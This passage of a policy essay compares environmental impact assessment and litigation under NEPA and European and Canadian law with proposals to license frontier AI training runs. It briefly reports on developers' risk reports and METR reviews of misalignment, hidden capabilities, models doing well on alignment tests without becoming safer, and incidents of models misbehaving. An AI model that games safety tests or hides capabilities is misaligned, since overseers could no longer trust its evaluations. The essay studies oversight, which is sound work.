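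Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, describes another way the requirement could matter. To write impact statements, both agencies had to employ biologists and other specialists whose training differed from that of the engineers and foresters in charge. These specialists sat in planning meetings and could warn that a weak analysis would cause trouble later. Their warnings carried weight because outsiders could read the statement, criticise it and sue. This partly answers Sax, since hired experts may hesitate to undermine an employer but can still have considerable influence inside an organisation that fears its critics.

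Evidence on how often assessment changed projects is thin, given how many impact statements have been written. Ortolano and Shepherd complained in 1995 that nearly all the effort had gone into preparing documents and running programmes, and very little into finding out what they achieved. The evidence is mostly case studies. A Dutch evaluation from 1994 found that assessment had led sponsors to withdraw some unsound projects, choose better locations for others and rewrite plans. In Taiwan, the public ridiculed a consultant's attempt to put a numerical value on the scenery that a dam on the Liwu River would destroy. After a second, independent assessment and a re-examination of the dam's economics, the government halted the project and made the area a national park.

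These are the exceptions. The most common good result in the case studies was a list of suggested mitigation measures. Assessment rarely changed a project's size or location, mainly because sponsors had made the important choices before it began, and in some cases had already started building. In 1999, Adam Barker and Christopher Wood compared assessment in eight European Union countries and reached a broadly similar conclusion. They found that it did lead to changes in projects, but that most were modest. Chimney Hollow fits the pattern, since the district accepted conditions and built the reservoir it had wanted.

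Case studies can't settle the argument for either side, because they would miss the most valuable effect of assessment. Ortolano and Shepherd point out that the need for an assessment may discourage a sponsor from ever proposing a damaging project, and nobody can count the projects that were never proposed. Case studies can also credit assessment with too much. A project that changed during its assessment might have changed anyway, since budgets shift and neighbours complain with or without an EIS. The record supports the limited claim that assessment often reduces harm at the margins of a project and occasionally stops one. It gives little support to the stronger claim that procedure alone reliably prevents the worst projects.

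How much of this would carry over to AI depends on which changes are easy to make before a training run. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, which is much easier than removing that knowledge from a finished model. It can also tighten security or plan a smaller run. The exemption in the first text of SB 1047 would have rewarded such choices, much as a mitigated finding does. Taylor's route looks less promising. Frontier developers already employ safety researchers, but a filing would give those researchers more influence only if outsiders could read and challenge it.

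### A test that a project can fail

European law gives authorities the power to refuse a project after one kind of assessment. The Habitats Directive of 1992 protects a network of wildlife sites across the European Union. If a project is likely to have a significant effect on one of these sites, national authorities must assess the project against the site's conservation objectives and may approve it only after establishing that it will not harm the site's integrity.

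In its 2004 *Waddenzee* ruling, the European Court of Justice set out how sure officials must be that a project will not harm a protected site before they approve it. Dutch officials had for years issued annual licences to boats that dredged the bed of the Wadden Sea for cockles, and two conservation groups challenged the licences. The Court held that every new licence counted as a project in need of assessment, even though the fishing was an old activity. Officials could grant one only where "no reasonable scientific doubt remains as to the absence of" harmful effects on the site. The Dutch government ended mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea in 2005.

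Under NEPA, an agency that is unsure about an effect may proceed once it discloses its uncertainty, whereas under *Waddenzee* authorities must refuse the application. The European court extended the principle in 2018, when it ruled that authorities could not rely on future measures to reduce nitrogen pollution unless the benefits were certain at the time of the assessment. The Netherlands had been approving farms, roads and housing in the expectation of such reductions. Its highest administrative court struck down the scheme in May 2019, which threw thousands of projects into doubt.

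A developer applying to train a frontier model could not pass a test like this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how far the best available evidence falls short of it, even for models that already exist. The company argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities. It also argues that its training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims the developer did not intend) that its tests missed. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Reasonable scientific doubt remains on all these points, and an application for a larger training run would add the possibility of sudden change to whatever doubts existed about the previous model. Under the Dutch nitrogen case, the regulator also could not count a promise to develop better safeguards during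 training, because that is a future measure of uncertain benefit.

Applied strictly, the *Waddenzee* standard would amount to a ban on frontier training until the science improved, which some people want, including the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A legislature that wanted to license training would need a more lenient standard, such as requiring that the expected risk be acceptably low. But when evidence is weak, the result depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof. Given the same documents, a regulator would refuse nearly every developer if developers had to prove that the risk was low, and approve nearly every developer if the regulator had to prove that it was high.

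A regulator can keep a strict test without banning everything by narrowing what the applicant must prove. The Habitats Directive does this by protecting particular sites with written objectives, and an ecologist can at least say what harm to a mudflat would look like. A training licence could likewise require near-certainty on a few specific points and require only honest estimates on the rest. One of those points might be that a named class of attacker could not copy the weights during the run.

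The directive also lets a government approve a harmful project for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest" if no alternative exists and the government compensates for the damage elsewhere. Ministers would want to be free to approve a training run on grounds of national security, so a licensing law for AI would probably acquire a similar exception, though it is hard to see what would count as compensation.

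### Assessments by AI companies

Before the current interest in frontier models, proposals for impact assessments of software mostly concerned systems that screen job applicants, price loans or allocate public benefits. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, traces the idea to NEPA and separates two purposes. The first is to make the people who build a system think about its effects early, while it is still easy to change. The second is to record their decisions and reasons so that the public can hold them to account and legislators can write better rules.

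Selbst expects the first purpose to fail in the short run. Only the company has the knowledge to carry out the assessment, so it will have considerable discretion over how to do it, which its managers will use to avoid liability and protect profits. Hiring outside assessors may not help much, because they depend on the industry for business and need a reputation for being easy to work with. Even a government may avoid its own procedure. Canada requires such assessments for automated decisions in federal departments, but Selbst cites a press report that the defence ministry had skirted the rules.

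Selbst considers the second purpose more robust because a record can be useful even when compliance is patchy. A legislator could still learn from a hundred mediocre assessments which harms companies look for and which they ignore. Selbst also thinks assessment suits cases where the harms are hard to measure, companies have too little reason to investigate them, and the public has no other way to find out. Frontier training fits that description fairly well. But this argument supports requiring documents in order to learn from them, and it gives little indication of whether any particular training run will be safe.

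Frontier developers have since produced many such documents voluntarily. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They based their 65 weighted criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

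The details resemble the complaints of the 1970s. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development, which left them free not to act. They tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and several measured their own risk against that of competitors, which would let standards slip across the whole industry. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. The uranium in the quarry at Chimney Hollow was a risk of that kind. Inside critics of the sort Taylor described were also scarce. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

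Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and a careful company can have a vague framework. The low marks also partly reflect strict grading, since a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score only 54 percent. Even so, the companies could score much higher by adopting each other's practices. The frameworks also make it hard to hold companies to account, because an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

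Legislation may make this worse. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that writes "we will pause training if the model passes test X" creates a liability, while one that writes "we may consider pausing" does not. Bardach and Pugliaresi described the same incentive, with lawsuits instead of fines. A regulator could counter it by prescribing what a framework must contain or by rejecting vague ones, but it would need staff who can recognize a good commitment.

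### What METR found at Anthropic

Risk reports are more demanding than frameworks, because a company has to reach a conclusion about particular models and defend it. Anthropic's August 2026 report comes close to a safety case. Its discussion of misalignment makes eight claims, gives arguments for them, and ends with an overall assessment. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, examined the report in October.

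The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, with the company's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low as of July. But the reviewers disagreed about why, attributing the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and giving much less credit to the company's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if it existed. Examples that the company left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

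The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. An outside body could therefore read the argument, reject much of it and say so publicly, which is more than we would expect if the harshest version of the paperwork critique were right.

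METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed very little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated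 an important field.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. Sax would have pointed out that this would change the document, but not necessarily the company's conduct. Better evidence of changed conduct comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that those decisions followed a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Written assessments may have helped the companies decide what to do, but the incidents seem to have prompted them to act.

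Ajeya Cotra of METR has doubts about asking evaluators to verify companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too general to prove or disprove. For example, companies report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra would rather have outsiders produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible so that others can check their judgement.

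Safety evidence is difficult to publish. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which the company gave it extensive access to private data. METR was free to state its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and a licensing authority would face the same problem with every application. NEPA's defenders rely on outside readers to keep the writers honest, but if the useful parts of a training application are secret, only the regulator can do that.

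In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company's policy calls for more caution. So two well-informed parties could examine finished models in daily use and remain unsure whether the models had crossed a written threshold. A developer applying for a pre-training licence would have to make that judgement before building the model.

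The applicant would also lack the two kinds of evidence that persuaded METR. In May, METR relied on what people had learned since the model's release, and no such experience exists before training. In October, it relied mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and a developer usually starts a larger training run to get past those limits.

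## The objection that assessment produces lawsuits and delay

Many later critics think impact statements give a project's opponents too much power, whereas Joseph Sax expected the statements to change too little. Outsiders can sue over an inadequate statement, so agencies write longer ones that will hold up in court. A group that cannot persuade an agency to drop a project may still delay it until the money or political support runs out. If a training licence worked the same way, a developer could satisfy the regulator and then be delayed by a year or more in court.

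### Calvert Cliffs

NEPA does not mention lawsuits. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that nobody raised judicial review of environmental studies when Congress debated the act. But the Administrative Procedure Act already let people challenge federal agencies' final decisions in court, and opponents of dams and power stations soon used it.

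The most important early case involved a nuclear plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, had taken eleven months to write its NEPA rules, which required little of the Commission. Its staff would prepare an impact statement, but the board hearing a licence application would ignore the statement unless someone raised an environmental objection. If another agency certified that a plant met water quality standards, the Commission would not assess water quality itself. It also refused to consider changing plants that were already under construction until their owners applied to operate them.

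The D.C. Circuit struck down these rules in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). It held that NEPA's procedures created "judicially enforceable duties", and that delay and cost did not excuse an agency from following them. The Commission had argued that the country urgently needed electricity. The court replied that urgency might justify a strict time limit in a particular case, but not a blanket ban on environmental questions. A government racing a foreign rival to build better AI would probably repeat the Commission's argument.

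The D.C. Circuit predicted a "flood of new litigation", and it came quickly. Bennon and Wilson cite official figures of 363 suits and 51 injunctions by March 1973, well above Anderson's count of 149 suits from about the same time. One early order stopped construction already under way on the Gillham Dam in Arkansas because the Army Corps of Engineers had not properly assessed the alternatives.

### How a case runs

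A plaintiff normally must wait for the agency's final decision before suing. The plaintiff must then show standing, which means a concrete injury that the project would cause and that a court could prevent. General concern for nature is not enough, so an environmental group usually names a member who fishes in the affected river or walks in the affected forest. Most cases begin in a district court, where a judge reads the documents the agency relied on and hears legal argument. There is no jury and usually no new evidence, and the losing side can appeal.

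In hard look review, the judge asks whether the agency considered the important effects, compared reasonable alternatives and gave reasons that fit its evidence. The judge does not decide whether the project is a good idea. An agency is more likely to lose over an omission than over a doubtful judgement, because judges tend to defer to its experts on subjects they studied but not on subjects they left out. Bennon and Wilson describe the result as a game of cat and mouse. Opponents search for an effect or alternative that nobody examined, while the agency tries to examine everything first, a practice officials call "litigation-proofing".

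A plaintiff who wins receives no damages. The court usually orders a remand, which sends the decision back to the agency for further review. It may also order vacatur, which cancels the approval in the meantime, or an injunction, which forbids work on the project. A judge can grant a temporary injunction early in a case, before deciding who is right. After any of these remedies, the agency can still approve the same project with a better impact statement.

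The Smokey Project in California shows how long these lawsuits can last. *The Procedural Hangover*, a study by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, recounts its history. In 2012, after a short assessment, the Forest Service approved a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. The group Conservation Congress sued in September 2013, arguing that the agency had neglected the threatened northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a judge agreed that the agency had failed to take a hard look or consider enough alternatives, and halted the project. The judge lifted the order in March 2018 after the Forest Service supplied more information, and the group lost its appeal in June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole area.

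The Breakthrough Institute concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire, but thinks the lawsuit probably harmed the owl more than the thinning would have. That may be right, but the injunction ended more than two years before the fire, so the court order did not cause all of the delay. The plaintiffs had also found a real fault in the assessment. A lawsuit can be justified and still do more harm than good, which makes it hard to design a rule that excludes only the bad ones.

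### Longer statements and slower reviews

Early impact statements were short. Between June and August 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 of them. Most were under 15 pages, and only six were longer than 85 pages. The White House council found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre in Utah, gives an average of more than 1,000 pages.

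Some of the growth reflects better science and the need to print and answer public comments, but there is fairly good evidence that fear of lawsuits contributes too. In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson describe, Forest Service officials deciding whether a project needed a full EIS often ranked the likelihood of litigation above the project's likely environmental impact. Research from the 1970s had already found that the Army Corps put more than twice as much effort into statements for controversial projects as into others. Controversy may be a reasonable sign that a project deserves study, but it is a poor measure of the damage the project will do.

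Completion times have fallen recently. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements and measures each from the notice of intent to the final document. The median was 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 and 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, 41 percent of which took two years or less. These figures exclude withdrawn statements and work done before the notice, but include periods when nobody was working on the statement. The council did not try to determine why some took so long.

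### How often opponents sue, how often they win and how long it takes

People who argue about NEPA often quote figures that seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race (2020) used government records of 1,499 suits filed between 2001 and 2013 to estimate that opponents challenged about one NEPA decision in 450. They concluded that critics may be overstating the litigation burden. The estimate is rough because nobody keeps a complete count of NEPA decisions. About 95 percent of those decisions are categorical exclusions, which hardly anyone would contest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* accepts the data but disputes Ruple and Race's conclusion.

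Lawsuits are far more common against large projects. Bennon and Wilson followed 355 energy and transport projects whose final environmental impact statements appeared between 2010 and 2018. They found that 28 percent faced a lawsuit and about a quarter faced a NEPA claim. Counting lawsuits of every kind, the rate was 64 percent for solar farms, 38 percent for wind farms and 26 percent for new highways, but some of these groups were small, with only 22 solar and 13 wind projects. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a study from the research institute Resources for the Future, found lawsuits against nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects. Solar projects were therefore sued more often than wind projects in the first sample and less often in the second, but lawsuits were common in both.

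A frontier training run would resemble these large projects more than the average NEPA decision, because it is expensive, rare and controversial, and a licence would apply only above a high threshold. One in four is therefore a better starting guess than one in 450, although neither figure comes from anything resembling AI.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80 percent. It concluded that lawsuits overwhelmingly function as a form of delay, because they seldom change the reviews. *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, a post on Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law scholars, objects that appeals are only the second stage of litigation. The sample leaves out agencies that settle and agencies that lose in district court and redo their study instead of appealing.

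The think tank's later study added district court cases, bringing the total to more than 1,400, and found that courts identified a legal flaw and ordered a remedy in 26 percent of rulings. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) describes the study as an improvement but argues that its policy conclusions still go well beyond its data. Ruple and Race report that between 2005 and 2013, the government won only 58 percent of the cases in which a court ruled on whether an EIS was adequate. Its overall win rate was higher partly because it won 86 percent of the cases decided on standing and similar threshold questions.

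The 2024 study also reported that courts heard 56 percent more appeals a year than in 2001 to 2015. That increase may come mostly from comparing two studies that counted cases differently. A longer series from the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) shows little change, with an average of 22 appeals court opinions a year from 2006 to 2012 and 23 a year from 2013 to 2022.

| Study | Sample | How often opponents sued | How often agencies lost | How long it took |
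|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | 1,499 suits filed 2001–2013 | About 1 in 450 decisions | 19% of outcomes, with another 18% settled or otherwise neutral | No figure of their own; they cite a median of 23 months |
| Bennon and Wilson | 355 large energy and transport projects | 28% of projects | No figure | No figure |
| Breakthrough Institute, 2024 study | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | No figure | About 20% of appeals | 4.2 years on average, from the environmental document to the end of the appeal |
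| Breakthrough Institute, later study | More than 1,400 district and appeals court cases | No figure | 26% of rulings | Median of 1 year 7 months in court |

The times in the last column do not measure how long work stopped. A builder may keep working during a lawsuit unless a judge orders a halt, and Ruple and Race count only 128 temporary orders in thirteen years. But a lawsuit can stop work without a court order, because a bank may refuse to lend to a project that could lose its permit. Bennon and Wilson found that sponsors were more likely to cancel projects that opponents had challenged. This does not prove that the lawsuits caused the cancellations, since weak or unpopular projects probably attract more challenges.

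### Other causes of delay

NEPA's defenders reply that fewer than one in a hundred actions must go through the slow process of a full EIS. Many things can delay those that do, including changes by the applicant, shortages of money, seasonal surveys and shifts in political priorities. Ruple and Race give the example of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, where the review has taken a long time mainly because of scientific uncertainty and a political fight. Other research attributes delays to staff turnover and inadequate budgets. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that supports stronger regulation, finds that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over the whole life of a project.

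The data on large projects partly support this objection. In Bennon and Wilson's sample, 65 percent of the new highways were still unfinished by autumn 2022, at least four years after their final impact statements. Opponents had sued over only 26 percent of the new highways, so lawsuits cannot directly explain most of that delay.

Fear of lawsuits might explain some of the delay. New highways spent an average of 9.6 years in the NEPA process, compared with 2.4 years for solar farms, which faced many more suits. Bennon and Wilson suggest that public road builders keep revising their studies to avoid litigation, while private energy companies have capital at stake and would rather finish quickly and risk being sued. If so, the threat of lawsuits can cause long delays even where few are filed. The difference might also have simpler causes, since highways and solar farms differ in their effects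 and funding.

Ruple and Race noticed a similar pattern across agencies. Those that took longer over their statements tended to face fewer lawsuits, though with only eight agencies to compare, the relationship was not statistically significant. They warn that strict deadlines could backfire if rushed statements lead to more suits. The warning is still sensible, because the median case lasts 23 months, and a delay of that length could easily outweigh a few months saved on the study.

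Much of this defence would not apply to a training licence. Supporters cannot point to thousands of routine approvals if the law covers only a handful of very large runs. The point about staff is more relevant, because a regulator with too few people who understand frontier models would be slow even if nobody sued.

### Seven County and the retreat of the courts

The Supreme Court has since made NEPA lawsuits much harder to win. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil fields of the Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways, wrote an EIS of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line. Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups challenged the approval. The D.C. Circuit ruled for them, holding that the Board should have looked more closely at the extra drilling the railway would encourage and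 at the refining of the oil far away.

On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with Justice Neil Gorsuch taking no part. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the lower court had failed to give the Board the substantial deference that NEPA cases require, and had wrongly made it study projects separate in time or place from the railway. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion went further than the dispute required. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen* quotes his complaint that NEPA had become "a blunt and haphazard tool employed by project opponents".

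The Court also limited what a plaintiff may gain by winning. *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that a judge does not always have to cancel a project's approval while the agency repairs a faulty impact statement. Construction may therefore continue even after a plaintiff proves that the study was inadequate.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject a railway because of what its customers would do with the oil, and so did not need to study those effects. The majority's rule applies even to effects that an agency can foresee.

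The difference between the two opinions would matter for AI because much of the harm people fear from a model would come from someone other than the developer misusing it, such as a criminal who attacks a hospital's computers. If a licensing law copied NEPA, a developer could cite the majority and argue that the regulator need not consider later misuse because it is separate from the training run. Under Sotomayor's approach, the regulator would have to consider misuse if it could refuse a licence on that ground. Congress could avoid the problem by listing the harms an application must cover.

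Glicksman (2025) attacks the decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, remarking in the subtitle that sweeping deference to agencies had "all of a sudden" become a "bedrock principle". Only a year earlier, the Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies about the meaning of unclear statutes. Courts are already relying on *Seven County* to uphold agencies, according to the NAEP's review of the 2025 cases.

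This answers much of the complaint about lawsuits but strengthens the older complaint about paperwork. In Serge Taylor's account, biologists inside the Army Corps had influence partly because outsiders could sue over a bad impact statement. If judges nearly always side with the agency, its managers have less reason to listen to the biologists.

### Deadlines and the end of the common rules

Congress had already tried to shorten reviews in 2023, when the Fiscal Responsibility Act put page limits into NEPA itself. The limits are 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals, though they exclude appendices. Regulations had recommended the same limits since 1978, with little success. The act also gave agencies two years to finish an EIS and one year for a shorter assessment. An agency can extend the deadline, but a project's sponsor can ask a court to enforce it, so the act also created a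 new kind of lawsuit.

It is too early to judge the deadlines by their results. The Council on Environmental Quality points out that many of the statements finished in 2024 had begun before the law changed. Agencies might also meet a deadline by doing more work before they publish the notice that starts the time limit.

President Trump then directed the council in January 2025 to propose rescinding its NEPA regulations, which had applied to all agencies. The council withdrew them that April and made the repeal final in January 2026. Agencies now follow the statute and their own procedures. Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* reports that the administration also declared an energy emergency, under which some energy projects would have an EIS within 28 days and a shorter assessment within 14. Solar and wind projects do not qualify. An agency can evidently produce an EIS in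 four weeks if the government requires it, but nobody yet knows how much an EIS written that quickly can reveal about a large project.

### Lawsuits over a training licence

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has compared mandatory assessments of algorithms to NEPA and warned that they would become just as long and slow. This concern is in some ways greater for frontier models than for dams. A dam floods a particular valley, but a general-purpose model might affect medicine, elections, computer security and almost everything else, so an opponent could always find an effect that the application had left out. The alternatives an assessment would have to consider are equally open-ended, since a developer could train a smaller model, use different data or wait a year for better safeguards.

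Delay would also take up a larger share of a model's commercial life than of a reservoir's. A reservoir that opens two years late can still supply water for a century. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Not every release would require a licence, because many need no new main training run. But a 19-month lawsuit, the median in the Breakthrough Institute's later study, would probably outlast the disputed model's commercial life.

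For the same reason, an ordinary lawsuit might have no effect on the run. Suppose a regulator grants a licence in March and the main run takes four months. An opponent sues in April and wins after 19 months, in November of the following year. By then the developer has trained the model, released it and perhaps replaced it. The court can order a better safety document, but it cannot undo the training. The lawsuit could affect the run only if a judge granted a temporary injunction in the first few weeks, which might lead the developer to abandon the run. Judges would have to decide quickly, with little technical knowledge and much of the evidence under seal.

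On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported that month. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, and they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Plaintiffs with that aim would benefit from delay alone. But they sued without a licensing law, so developers will face litigation whether or not one is passed. A licence could even reduce litigation if Congress made compliance a defence against such suits.

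It is less clear whether such groups could challenge a licence in federal court. Someone who fishes below a proposed dam has an obvious stake in it, whereas the danger from a model that has not yet been trained is uncertain and falls on nearly everyone. Federal judges are often reluctant to accept such an injury as grounds for standing, and Congress has only limited power to make them. A developer refused a licence could establish standing more easily by pointing to its lost investment. Unless the law corrected for this, the regulator would have to defend its refusals in court much more often than its approvals, and it might become too ready to approve.

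A legislature could leave enforcement to a public official, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done with the Attorney General. That would prevent an unhappy neighbour or a rival company from suing to delay a training run, but it would also leave the public with no remedy if the official did nothing. A compromise would let outsiders sue over a few clear failures, such as a regulator granting a licence without the required security inspection. A judge could decide such a claim without predicting what the model will do.

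The standard of review matters just as much. If judges applied the hard look of the 1970s, developers would have good reason to overload the regulator with material about every conceivable effect. If judges deferred as *Seven County* requires, most challenges would fail quickly, and the quality of the evidence would depend almost entirely on the regulator. That might be acceptable if the regulator had independent experts and the power to refuse approval, but it would work poorly if the regulator relied on the developer's own account, which is roughly how NEPA's critics saw the agencies that wanted to build dams.

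Any workable licence would also need deadlines measured in weeks, both for the regulator's decision and for any lawsuit. Ordinary federal law allows six years to file a NEPA claim, although most plaintiffs file within months. The licensing law would have to specify what happens if the regulator misses its own deadline. An American drug company can generally begin human trials 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. A similar rule for training would protect developers from a slow regulator, but it would let the most complicated applications through whenever the staff ran out of time.

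## The case for evidence in stages, with monitoring after approval

A regulator with 30 days to judge a model before it is trained could ask for less evidence at the start and more as the model develops. People who favour this approach think the main fault of environmental assessment is that it ends at approval. An agency makes its forecast when it knows least about the project, and usually has no duty to check the forecast later.

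The legal scholar Karkkainen traces the complaints about paperwork and delay to a single cause: forecasts are always inexact, and opponents can always contest them. Karkkainen proposes that agencies monitor what happens after approval and adjust their mitigation in response. An agency that avoided a full EIS by promising to replace a wetland might have to survey the new wetland for several years and replant it if it failed. The first forecast could then be shorter, because the agency could correct its mistakes later.

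Specialists call this work follow-up. The International Association for Impact Assessment's *Impact Assessment Follow-up* divides it into monitoring, evaluating the data, acting on them, communicating with the people affected, and deciding who is responsible for this work. Developers can act on the data only while they can still change something. The operator of a dam can release more water for fish, but cannot easily restore a flooded valley. Likewise, an AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights have been published or stolen.

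### Reopening an assessment

American agencies sometimes have to supplement an environmental impact statement (EIS) when a project or the facts about it change. The main Supreme Court case on this duty concerned the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon. The Army Corps of Engineers finished its first EIS for the dam in 1971 and admitted it needed to know more about turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, which affects fishing. It later delayed a supplement to see what happened at Lost Creek, a sister dam nearing completion. Measurements there increased its confidence in its computer model, and it published the supplement in 1980. An AI developer does something similar when it checks a forecasting method on a smaller model.

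Four Oregon groups sued in 1985, demanding a second supplement. They relied on a soil survey and on an internal memo by two state biologists, who thought the dam would harm fishing downstream. The Corps hired two independent experts, who found significant faults in the study behind the memo. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously accepted the Corps' decision not to write another supplement. An agency must write one if it still has a major action to take and new information shows significant effects that it has not considered. But it need not start again whenever new information appears, and judges should generally defer to its experts on technical questions. (The Corps had also lost on a separate point, the combined effect of three dams on the river. It never finished Elk Creek and cut a gap through the structure in 2008 to let fish pass.)

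An agency's duty to supplement its environmental review depends on whether it still has something to decide. *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) concerned federal land in Utah where off-road vehicle use had increased after the Bureau of Land Management approved its plan for the area. The Supreme Court held that the Bureau had no duty to supplement its review because the major action was the plan's approval, which was complete. According to Legal Planet's *The problem of stale NEPA reviews* (2013), whose writer had played a small part on the losing side, the ruling significantly reduced the duty.

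The plan also said that one damaged area "will be monitored and closed if warranted", and the plaintiffs sought a court order requiring the Bureau to run a monitoring programme. The Court refused because a land use plan's statements about future work are not binding unless the plan clearly makes them so. It added that enforcing such statements would lead the Bureau to write vaguer plans. This is plausible, since California's power to fine developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them much the same incentive.

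Under a law modelled on these rulings, a developer could treat its licence as final. If the model did something alarming two months into training, the regulator would have no decision left to make and no reason to reopen the assessment. Congress could prevent this by requiring a separate decision at each stage and making monitoring a binding condition of the licence.

### Follow-up in Canada

Canadian law has provided for follow-up since the Environmental Assessment Act of 1992. *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA* (Noble and Storey, 2004) explains that the act defined follow-up as checking the accuracy of an assessment and the effectiveness of mitigation, but let officials decide whether a project needed it. The act's successor, the Impact Assessment Act of 2019, makes follow-up mandatory for the projects it covers.

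Monitoring under the Canadian system was often of little use. The company running the Rabbit Lake uranium mine in Saskatchewan had about 7,000 samples of air, water, sediment, plants and fish from two decades. But it had changed its method of testing fish three times in the 1980s and discarded two years of data over quality problems. A review panel found that few of the fish data were comparable. By 1986 nobody could find the vegetation plots the company had marked out in 1979. AI developers often replace their tests as models master them, so a licence would need to require developers to keep some tests unchanged throughout a training run.

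*Long-standing problems impair environmental assessment* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2009) reports that Canadian federal bodies had begun roughly 80,000 assessments since 1995, but the responsible agency did not know whether they had helped to protect the environment. The agency had never set up the comprehensive quality assurance programme that federal law required.

Noble and Storey conclude that follow-up should focus more on whether a project achieved the intended result than on whether the forecast was accurate. Their best example is the construction of the Hibernia oil platform in Newfoundland. Only eight of 86 social and economic forecasts could be audited, and some of those were badly wrong. The project employed 4,019 people in 1994, compared with a forecast of 2,265. But the builders had planned from the start to house workers in a self-contained camp that they could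 enlarge, so nearby villages avoided most of the expected disruption. At the Sizewell B nuclear station in England, the monitoring was thorough but the measures to limit harm did not work. During peak construction in 1990, drink-driving cases rose by 125 percent in three months.

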